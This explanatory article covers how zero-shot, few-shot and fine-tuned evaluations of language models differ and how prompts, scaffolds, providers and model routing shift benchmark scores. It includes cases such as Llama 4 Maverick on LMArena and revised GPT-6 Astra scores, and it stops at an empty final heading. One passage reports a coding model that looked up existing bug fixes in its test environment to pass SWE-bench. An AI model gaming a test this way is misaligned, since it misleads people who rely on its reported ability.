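# Zero-shot and fine-tuned evaluation of AI models: what counts as testing an unmodified model, and what each kind of test shows

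## What zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned testing mean

Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned evaluation are ways of testing an AI model that differ in how much of the task the tester shows the model beforehand. In a zero-shot test, the model gets an instruction but no solved examples. A few-shot test adds a small number of solved examples to the instruction. In a fine-tuned evaluation, the tester first trains the model on examples of the task, often thousands of them. The same model can score very differently in each setting, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

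### Weights, prompts and benchmarks

Most of the models discussed here are language models, programs that estimate what comes next in a stretch of text. They calculate each estimate using a huge set of stored numbers called weights, which are set during training. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. Each adjustment is called a gradient update. Much of today's vocabulary for testing comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

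Once training ends, the model's weights stay fixed. A user writes a prompt, which is the input text, and the model continues it. In *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Lapata gives an example in which a prompt gets a model to classify film reviews without any change to its weights. The prompt lists two short reviews, each followed by a verdict ("Subpar acting" is negative, "Beautiful film" is positive), and then a third review, "Amazing", with the verdict missing. The model gives "positive" a probability of 88 percent as the next word and "negative" 10 percent.

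A review together with its correct verdict is a labelled example. A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled examples plus a rule for scoring answers. One question in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, is which 20th-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. Its scoring rule accepts several spellings of Marcel Duchamp's name, as well as his pseudonym R. Mutt. Benchmarks often have a training set, which developers may use to prepare a model, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring.

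### The older meaning of zero-shot

The term zero-shot predates GPT-3 and originally had a different meaning. It is modelled on "one-shot learning", a computer vision term for learning to recognise a category from a single example. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) defined the problem as learning a classifier that must predict labels missing from its training set. An ordinary classifier cannot do this because it can only choose among the labels it was trained on.

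The solution is to give the system a description instead of examples. Suppose a vision system has trained on labelled pictures of horses, tigers and pandas, but never on a zebra. From those pictures it can learn to detect properties such as stripes, a horse-like shape, or black and white colouring. Someone then tells it that a zebra looks like a black and white striped horse, and it applies the label "zebra" to any picture where it detects that combination. *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) also uses the zebra example, and reports that the approach had not got beyond a proof of concept because computers at the time detected such properties unreliably.

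Later vision research broadened the meaning of "zero-shot". The term usually referred to testing a model on unseen categories of object, but *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the image model CLIP, extended it to testing on unseen datasets. CLIP had learned to judge whether a picture and a piece of text belong together. To test it, the researchers wrote a caption for every class in a benchmark, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and took the best-fitting caption as CLIP's answer. On ImageNet, a benchmark of object photographs, CLIP reached 76.2 percent accuracy without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training pictures. An earlier system tested the same way had reached 11.5 percent.

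But a training collection as large as CLIP's may well contain captioned pictures of zebras. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) says that good zero-shot results depend mostly on whether the training data already included the concepts in the test, and that it is unclear whether such tests should still be called zero-shot. The term originally meant that the model had never seen the category in training. Language-model researchers now use it without that requirement.

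The meaning of "few-shot" also varies between fields. A few-shot test of a language model involves no training, but in the CLIP paper it means training a small classifier, with new weights, on a few labelled pictures per class. On average, CLIP using captions alone matched a classifier trained on CLIP's image features with four pictures per class.

### The four settings of the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues ordered their settings by how much task-specific data each one uses. They illustrated them with English-to-French translation, an example Lapata writes out in full.

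In fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", or "peppermint" and "menthe poivrée", with a gradient update after each one. After going through the whole dataset, it is given "cheese" without a translation and should answer "fromage". Few-shot testing puts the same pairs in the prompt, which starts with the instruction to translate English to French, lists sea otter, peppermint and plush giraffe with their French equivalents, and ends with "cheese" and an arrow. The one-shot prompt is the same except that sea otter is the only example. The zero-shot prompt contains just the instruction and the word "cheese".

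| Setting | Labelled examples | Weights | Advantages the authors list | Drawbacks the authors list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, in a training set | Change | Strong scores on many benchmarks | Needs a new large dataset for every task; may do badly on inputs unlike the training data; may exploit accidental patterns in that data |
| Few-shot | Typically 10 to 100, in the prompt | Stay the same | Needs far less task data; less risk of learning an overly narrow version of the task | Scored much worse than the best fine-tuned models up to 2020; still needs some task data |
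| One-shot | 1, in the prompt | Stay the same | Closest to the way people receive some tasks | None of its own |
| Zero-shot | 0 | Stay the same | Most convenient; may be more robust; avoids most accidental patterns | Hardest setting; the instruction can leave the expected answer unclear |

A fine-tuned model can learn accidental patterns in its training data. If the negative reviews in a training set all happen to be long, the model can learn to call long reviews negative, and it will do well on a test set with the same quirk without judging any opinions. Brown and colleagues therefore warn that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score, even one nominally at human level, may exaggerate how well the model does the underlying task.

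Zero-shot testing can understate a model's ability, because even people may need an example before they understand the format of a task. Someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, for instance, might not know which columns or records to include. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some such cases. One-shot testing has its own row because it resembles how people are sometimes given tasks. Those who hire workers on an online platform such as Mechanical Turk commonly give them one demonstration of the job.

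"Few" has no fixed value. GPT-3 could take only as many examples as fit in its context window, the 2,048 tokens of text it could take in at once. The researchers drew the examples at random from each benchmark's training set, using 64 for TriviaQA and 32 for each task in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The name of a setting also doesn't specify the wording, choice or order of the examples. Lapata shows four-shot results for ten sets of examples, with each set in every possible order, and accuracy varies widely.

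The course notes for CS324, a Stanford course on language models, make the same main distinction as the GPT-3 paper, between methods that train on the examples and methods that put them into a prompt. The notes then divide the second group by the number of examples. That whole group can be called prompt-only evaluation, which covers any test that changes the model's input but not its weights.

### In-context learning and an ambiguous phrase

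Brown and colleagues use the term in-context learning for a model picking up a task from its prompt. They describe two loops. The outer loop is training, which slowly changes the model's weights and gives it a wide range of skills and patterns. In the inner loop, the model uses those skills and patterns to adapt to the task in a single prompt, and it doesn't retain what it picks up after that prompt.

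The paper leaves open whether the inner loop amounts to learning, and its vocabulary is deliberately neutral on the question. A model that translates "cheese" after three examples cannot have learned French from them, so the examples must have helped it identify a task it already knew. The authors think that unscrambling the letters of a word, or using an invented word in a sentence, is more likely to be new to the model at test time. They describe a continuum between recognizing a known task and learning a new one, and suggest that GPT-3's position on it may vary from task to task. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that "zero-shot learning" involves no learning process in the traditional sense.

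The GPT-3 paper also has a footnote on the phrase "zero-shot transfer", which earlier work had sometimes used for the whole approach of steering a trained model through its prompt. The approach is zero-shot in the sense that it involves no gradient updates, but the prompt often contains demonstrations, so the model is not really working from zero examples. To avoid this confusion, the paper names each setting after the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

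*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, described its results as zero-shot, but Brown and colleagues write that some of them would be better described as one-shot or few-shot. The summarisation test does fit their later definition of zero-shot, since the researchers only added "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. However, the translation prompt included pairs of English and French sentences, and the prompt for the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions included sample questions with their answers. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of Natural Questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 14.6 percent zero-shot and 29.9 percent few-shot. GPT-3's few-shot result is the closer comparison, even though GPT-2's was labelled zero-shot, because both models were given examples in the prompt.

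### How far apart the scores were

GPT-3's results give a sense of how much the setting can matter. They are old, and the model was weak by current standards, but few papers have reported the same model in three settings on so many benchmarks.

TriviaQA scores a model by the percentage of questions it answers correctly. CoQA, which asks a series of conversational questions about a document, uses a measure called F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that the model produced. If the reference answer is "only on moonlit nights" and the model writes "moonlit nights", then P is 1, R is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

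| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (percent) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| WebQuestions (percent) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions (percent) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| DROP (F1) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The last column shows other models of the time, because Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work. The table therefore does not show how much GPT-3 would have gained from training on these tasks. For TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions, the column gives the score of the best fine-tuned model that, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. A fine-tuned system that could search Wikipedia reached 68.0 percent on TriviaQA, the same score GPT-3 got when given one example.

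Going from no examples to many raised GPT-3's score by 6.9 points on TriviaQA and 3.5 points on CoQA. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the score nearly tripled. The authors suggest that these questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data, and that the examples helped it adjust. Examples also helped on DROP, which tests counting and arithmetic on a passage of text, but GPT-3 still scored more than 50 points below the best fine-tuned system.

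More examples do not always mean a higher score. On LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent zero-shot, 72.5 percent one-shot and 86.4 percent few-shot. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so a language model often produces some other reasonable continuation. The few-shot prompt presented the task as filling in a blank, with several completed examples to show that the answer was one final word. One example apparently was not enough to convey this, although the zero-shot prompt used a different format, so the number of examples is not the only difference behind the three scores. At least part of the gain from examples can therefore come from showing the model what kind of answer is required.

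On some tasks, examples in the prompt help newer models less than they helped older ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested recent models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, using examples that spelled out the reasoning as well as the answer. These examples brought little or no improvement over a plain instruction, and even examples written by stronger models did better only in certain configurations. But *ZeroTuning* (2025) reports that one or two examples still raised accuracy on most of four datasets, and attributes this largely to clearer patterns and better formatting. In one sentiment test, models without examples sometimes answered "neutral" when only "positive" and "negative" were permitted. It is no longer safe to assume that few-shot beats one-shot and one-shot beats zero-shot, which Lapata gives as a rule of thumb for GPT-3's generation.

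### A fine-tuned model and a fine-tuned evaluation

The original GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers today usually follow that stage with post-training, which is further general training that teaches a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and reason through problems. Post-training changes the weights of an already trained model, so it is fine-tuning in the plain sense of the word. Nearly every model the public can use is fine-tuned in this sense. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) treats both stages as present in every modern language model and credits the two together with the ability to do tasks zero-shot.

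In a fine-tuned evaluation, the tester trains the model for the particular test, normally on the benchmark's training set, and then measures its performance. Asking an ordinary chatbot for the French word for "cheese" is a zero-shot test of a fine-tuned model, because the developer's general training took place earlier and for other purposes. It becomes a fine-tuned evaluation if a researcher first trains the chatbot on ten thousand English–French pairs, even though the final prompt still contains no examples. Under definitions that mention only the prompt, such as the one in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, both tests are zero-shot. Under the scheme in the GPT-3 paper, only the first is, because zero-shot testing also requires that nobody has updated the weights for the task.

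The two kinds of test measure different things. Suppose a company reports that its fine-tuned model scored 60 percent on a legal benchmark. If the company tested its released model (the exact version that customers can use) with instructions only, customers can expect roughly that performance on similar questions. If it first trained a copy on two thousand questions from the benchmark's training set, no customer has the system that scored 60 percent, and the released model could score much lower. A safety tester might care more about the trained copy's score, since an outsider who can train the model could build such a system too. The boundary between the two kinds of test is not always clear, because general post-training can include a lot of practice on the same kind of task that a benchmark later poses "zero-shot".

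## When a tested model counts as unmodified

Calling a tested model "unmodified" can mean that nobody trained it for the test, that it had no help from the task's own data, or that it is the same product customers use. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A company can leave the weights alone but run the test with software that nobody outside the company has, for example, and a fine-tuned model can be free for anyone to download. A score is easier to interpret with the answers to three separate questions:

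1. Did anyone change the weights for the test?
2. Did anyone use data from the task, such as labelled examples?
3. Can users get the system that took the test?

The first question excludes general post-training. The second covers training data, worked examples in a prompt, and labelled questions that a tester used to choose between prompts. The answer to the third can differ between users because companies reserve some versions for approved customers.

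### From rewording a prompt to full fine-tuning

Testers have many ways to raise a score. The table lists the main ones, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

| What the tester does | Changes the weights? | Uses task data? | Can users get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the prompt | No | Only if labelled questions guided the choice of wording | Yes, if the tester publishes the prompt |
| Adds worked examples | No | Yes | Yes, if they have similar examples |
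| Changes sampling settings or allows more attempts | No | Not usually | Often, but they need a way to recognise the right attempt |
| Raises the reasoning effort | No | No | Only at the levels on sale |
| Adds tools or a scaffold | No | Not usually | Only if the scaffold is available |
| Trains vectors and adds them to the input | No | Yes | Rarely, unless they can run the model themselves |
| Trains an adapter | Yes, in effect | Yes | Only if the tester releases it or they can train one |
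| Fine-tunes the whole model | Yes | Yes | Only if the tester releases it or they can repeat the training |

A tester who tries fifty prompt wordings on labelled questions and keeps the best one has used task data, even if the final prompt contains no examples. Developers sometimes address this in footnotes. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, OpenAI disclosed that it had added instructions on tidy coding for one programming benchmark. It said that it had not optimised the wording for that benchmark, and that the text resembled part of the standing instructions in Codex, its coding agent, so Codex users were already getting something similar.

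Worked examples, like those in GPT-3's few-shot prompts, always count as task data, although they leave the weights alone.

Sampling settings, mainly temperature, control how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the next word it rates most probable, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 percent in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four.

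Sol's gain is smaller than chance alone would suggest. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, a model with a success rate of p would solve a share 1 − (1 − p)⁴ of the tasks within four attempts. For Sol that would be about 96 percent. Its actual score was much lower, so it must have failed many of the same tasks every time. Customers can also run a model four times, but this only helps if they can tell which answer is correct, and they don't have a benchmark's answer key.

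Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. Scores ranged from 58 to 66 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and the highest setting used 11 times as many tokens as the lowest. A developer may also test a model at an effort level that it doesn't offer to customers. The tested model then has the released weights, and the tester has used no task data, but customers can't get that performance.

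A scaffold gives the model tools, keeps track of its work and controls when it continues. It normally involves no task data, though a faulty set-up can let some in. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, an article in The Decoder, describes how this happened with IQuest-Coder, a coding model that beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench. That benchmark asks models to fix real software bugs. A developer found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full history, including changes made after the bug, and that the model had looked up the existing fixes. The model could do this without being trained on the fixes, but its score still depended on having access to them.

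The next method involves training but leaves the weights unchanged. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A tester can add vectors that don't correspond to any real word and adjust them by gradient updates on labelled examples until the model does the task better. Strictly speaking, this is prompt-only evaluation because only the input changes, but it can use as much labelled data as fine-tuning. Customers of a commercial model usually can't use this method, because they can send the model text or images but not their own vectors.

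An adapter is a small set of new weights that a tester trains while the original ones stay fixed. In a common type called LoRA, the model uses W + BA in place of a grid of original weights, W, where B and A are two much smaller grids and training changes only those two. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. When interpreting a score, readers should count an adapter as a change to the weights, even though the original model's file stays the same, because the model now calculates with different numbers. Anyone can also add BA to W permanently and save the result as an ordinary model file.

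Full fine-tuning can update every original weight. It normally happens before the test, though some systems also train during it, on the solved examples that come with each test puzzle. If the developer then releases the fine-tuned model, the answer to all three questions is yes. All three answers are no for an internal model that its developer tests with a plain instruction and never releases. Many people would call the internal model unmodified, but customers learn less from its score about what they can use.

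### How far scores move when the weights stay the same

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI measured several of these effects. One test case was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The benchmark is simple to run, but the four software packages that Epoch AI compared all use different prompts. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and others only specify the answer format. The packages' default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

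Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, and Epoch AI did not find the differences statistically significant. With 198 questions and a score near 77 percent, the standard error of a single run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so scores of 74 and 80 are each one standard error from the middle. Runs with identical settings varied by a similar amount. The result is therefore weak evidence that prompt wording matters on this benchmark, and better evidence that a gap of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

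Scaffolds had a much clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench, changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of a benchmark's set-up. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading commercial product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. A standard scaffold may suit one model better than another, but customising it for each model makes the scores hard to compare and lets testers tune the scaffold to the benchmark.

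The company that runs the model can matter even more. When a model's weights are public, many providers sell access to it, and their results can differ widely. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on GLM-4.6 through a range of providers. The Decoder counted 15 providers in the results, with accuracy ranging from around 80 percent at the best to below 40 percent at the worst.

Much of that spread probably has little to do with the quality of the model's answers. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times after an error and then marked it as failed. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty replies or cut the model off before it had finished. Epoch AI normally leaves such errors out of its published scores, but it counted them here to compare the providers. The low scores do reflect a real problem for customers, who may not get an answer from those services,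 but they don't show that GLM-4.6 is worse at science there.

Some setup errors are harder to notice. When Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary called OpenRouter, the reasoning effort setting was not passed on correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who had tried only one level would have reported a "high effort" score without knowing that the setting had no effect. The choice of interface can also change a score when nothing is broken. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user.

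Scoring rules can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Llama 4 Scout's score on the firm's index rose from 36 to 43, while the larger Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 49 to 50.

Together, these differences can change a score substantially. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) compared the score tables that several companies published in one week of September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9 percent on AutomationBench for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3 percent for the same model. Marie argues that a gap this size is unlikely to reflect the model's ability alone, and that a score on an agentic benchmark (one where the model carries out a task over many steps) reflects the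 whole system tested. Companies also copy rivals' scores from leaderboards or from one another's announcements, so a table that looks like a single experiment can combine results from several.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. People choose the better of two models' answers, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on 5 April 2025, reported a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

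The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (The Verge, 2025) reported that Meta described this version elsewhere in its materials as "optimized for conversationality". The publicly downloadable model was a different version. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder, the experimental version consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

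The 30-place drop probably makes the difference in quality look larger than it was. The Decoder notes that neighbouring models on the leaderboard often have nearly the same rating, and that some older systems ranked above popular Anthropic models. But Meta had promoted its release using a second-place ranking earned by a model that was not in the release.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also did well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets was "simply not true". He said users were seeing uneven quality because services had not yet set the models up properly. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. According to The Verge, the entry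 did not explicitly break LMArena's rules at the time.

Meta had changed the weights, though not necessarily for this test. LMArena has no fixed set of answers that a model could memorise, so even if Al-Dahle's denial is accurate, Meta may still have tuned the model to please voters. The clearest problem concerns the third question, because users could not get the version that ranked second. The independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me" for this reason.

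Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's article *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. That would be a broader problem than a single leaderboard entry. If each score in a table comes from whichever variant did best on that benchmark, no single model may be able to achieve them all. LeCun's remarks, as reported there, do not establish which variants Meta used elsewhere or how much they changed the scores.

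Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the model Arena tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also let companies choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before each conversation. The later policy omits the sentence allowing this.

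Companies may still test several variants anonymously and release the best one. Users can then get the tested model, but its score may be slightly inflated, because the winner of many noisy comparisons has usually had some luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to critics of this practice, estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated D points higher than its opponent should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, which is 51.6 percent for an 11-point lead. LMArena also says that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release. The site is assessing its own policy, but an effect of that size would be far too small to explain what happened with Maverick.

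### The revised scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It withdrew the announcement soon afterwards and reposted it later that afternoon, for reasons it said were unrelated to the scores. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that several scores had changed. Some later changed back.

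| Model and benchmark | First version (percent) | Revised (percent) | Afterwards (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI's hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's hallucination test | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83, then 87.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
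| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's recent-exploits test | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

In the last row's test, a model tries to exploit 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser. The disputed score belongs to the older Sol model, not to Astra. OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the original 5.5 percent because the 11.5 percent reflected a reasoning level that was not commercially available for Sol.

OpenAI restored the lower figure but added a footnote with a different explanation. According to OpenAI, the 5.5 percent was an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol at maximum effort would not face, and Sol had scored 11.5 percent at similar settings with fewer limits. If OpenAI got the 11.5 percent with an effort level it doesn't sell, 5.5 percent describes the product better, but if the turn limit stopped Sol too early, 11.5 percent may be closer to what customers would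 see. Sol's weights are the same in both accounts, and the disagreement is only about the third question. The six-point gap is also small in absolute terms, about one more flaw out of 20 if the test weights them equally. By comparison, Astra scored 39.0 percent.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had corrected the scores to give its best estimate of the performance available to users, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, scaffold and run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation gave hardly any details of the hallucination test, such as how many questions it had. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late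 changes but thought companies should explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

The revisions don't settle the question. Some made Astra look better, others helped its rivals, and the halved hallucination rate did not last. OpenAI has at least done part of what Chen suggested. It keeps a dated list of corrections to Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies the model, and recorded there on 22 September that it had revised Astra's HealthBench values (OpenAI, 2026).

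OpenAI states in the announcement that its scores "are the maximum at any effort", so each one comes from whichever reasoning level did best on that benchmark. This standing policy may matter more than the revisions. It raises scores even when effort makes no real difference. If a model is equally good at five settings, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3 points, the highest of the five will on average be about 3.5 points too high. A customer who uses one setting throughout should not expect to match every score in the table.

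Astra's best-known score, on ARC-AGI-3, also depended on the scaffold. In this benchmark, a model has to work out unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind it, tested Astra with its own minimal scaffold and with one from OpenAI that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the foundation's scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 percent at maximum effort, while with OpenAI's it scored 99.9 percent at high effort and 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to none.

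Customers can use the system that scored 99.9 percent, since OpenAI's scaffold relies on documented features that any developer can call. Astra's weights were the same in both tests, and OpenAI says that its settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The answers to the three questions therefore give good support for counting the score as an unmodified model's. However, OpenAI's table compares it with 7.8 percent for Sol, which used the foundation's scaffold, so the gap reflects a difference in scaffolds as well as models. With the foundation's scaffold for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

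### Services that switch between models

The third question is harder to answer when a product uses more than one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automatic checks that screen each request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps. Developers who connected their own software got a refusal unless they had turned on an option to send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic and the testers call this rerouting "fallback".

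When Fable 5 did not answer a question itself, testers could let Opus 4.8 answer it, count it as a failure, or leave it out. Artificial Analysis (2026) took the first approach, and the resulting score of 64.9 was the highest on its index. Opus 4.8 had handled about 8 percent of the tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, published scores under the first two approaches. The choice hardly affected its overall index, which was 75.14 percent with fallback and 74.92 percent with refusals counted as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a much larger difference on GPQA Diamond, where Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent with fallback, in second place, and 55.56 percent without it, in 94th. The difference amounts to about 75 of the 198 questions, which Fable 5 presumably refused and Opus 4.8 got right.

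The case for testing the whole service is that customers buy and use it. Someone who asks a chemistry question in Anthropic's app gets an answer, and a score that counts that answer as a failure would mislead them. The 55.56 percent score also doesn't mean that Fable 5 knows little science, because the model never saw the flagged questions. Fallback may be uncommon in everyday use. Artificial Analysis found it on 2 percent of tasks in a benchmark of professional work, and Anthropic put it at fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

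The argument for testing a single model is that a blended score credits Fable 5 with another model's answers. It can't show whether Fable 5 is better at biology than Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 answered most of the biology questions. A blended score can also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic can change how strict its checks are without retraining either model. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, the testers reported results separately for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and tasks the checks diverted. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8, and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6 percent. The tasks a model handles alone are not a random sample, so its score on them can be compared only with other models' scores on the same tasks.

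Testing the model without its safeguards would measure its ability more cleanly, and safety testers use helpful-only models for a similar reason. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that such a score describes a version the public can't use. Blended scores are more useful to most customers, while researchers who want to know how much a new model has improved will find single-model scores more useful. Testers can serve both groups by publishing both scores and the fallback rate.

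Mixing the approaches in one table is more likely to mislead readers. In its Astra announcement, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer the requests that Fable 5.1 refused on a health benchmark. It left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. For a cybersecurity benchmark, it listed scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, under Fable's name. OpenAI disclosed all of this in footnotes, but a reader who looked only at the column headings would assume that every Fable score came from the same system.

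Arena lists only "first-party foundation models", a rule that appears to exclude services that pass requests to other companies' models. It is less clear how the rule applies to a company that switches between its own models. Anthropic still does this with its newer Fable 5.2, which sends many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams with legitimate work in these fields can apply for adjusted safeguards, so an approved laboratory and an ordinary subscriber may get answers to the same question from different models.

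## What a score in each setting shows about ability

A test score describes one system under one set of conditions. People usually want to infer something broader from it, such as whether a model can do a kind of work, or whether anyone could get it to. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that in most AI evaluations, researchers skip this inference and treat the score as a direct measurement of capability, without explaining what they mean by the term.

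A model's score depends partly on the elicitation procedure, which is everything the tester does to get a good performance from the model, including the prompt, any worked examples, the tools and the number of attempts. If the model passes, at least one procedure works. If it fails, a different procedure might still succeed. A claim that the model cannot pass therefore covers every procedure that someone could carry out within stated limits on data, computing power and skill. One pass within those limits refutes the claim, but one failure is not enough to prove it.

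A fine-tuned model needs its own symbol, M + D, where M is the original model and D is the data used to fine-tune it. S(M + D, e) is then a score for the original model and the data together. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, likewise treat the models before and after fine-tuning as different models. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the existing model's weights.

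### An invented example

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort complaint letters into twelve categories, and needs it to sort at least 60% of them correctly. On a test of 100 letters, the model gets 20 right with only an instruction, 45 with five worked examples in the prompt, and 80 after fine-tuning on 3,000 letters that staff have already sorted. The standard error of the 45% score is about 5 percentage points, so bad luck probably doesn't explain why the model fell short of 60% with five examples.

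The released model failed with this instruction. A customer who uses the same instruction on similar letters should expect about 20 in 100 to be right, but this doesn't show that the model can't sort complaints, because the tester tried only one wording. A user who gives the model five examples gets a better score that is still below the pass mark. Fifty examples, or a better choice of five, might be enough. Someone who has the 3,000 letters and knows how to train the model can build a system that passes, but the score of 80 doesn't show that some prompt would get the released model to 60.

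### Why a failure usually shows less than a pass

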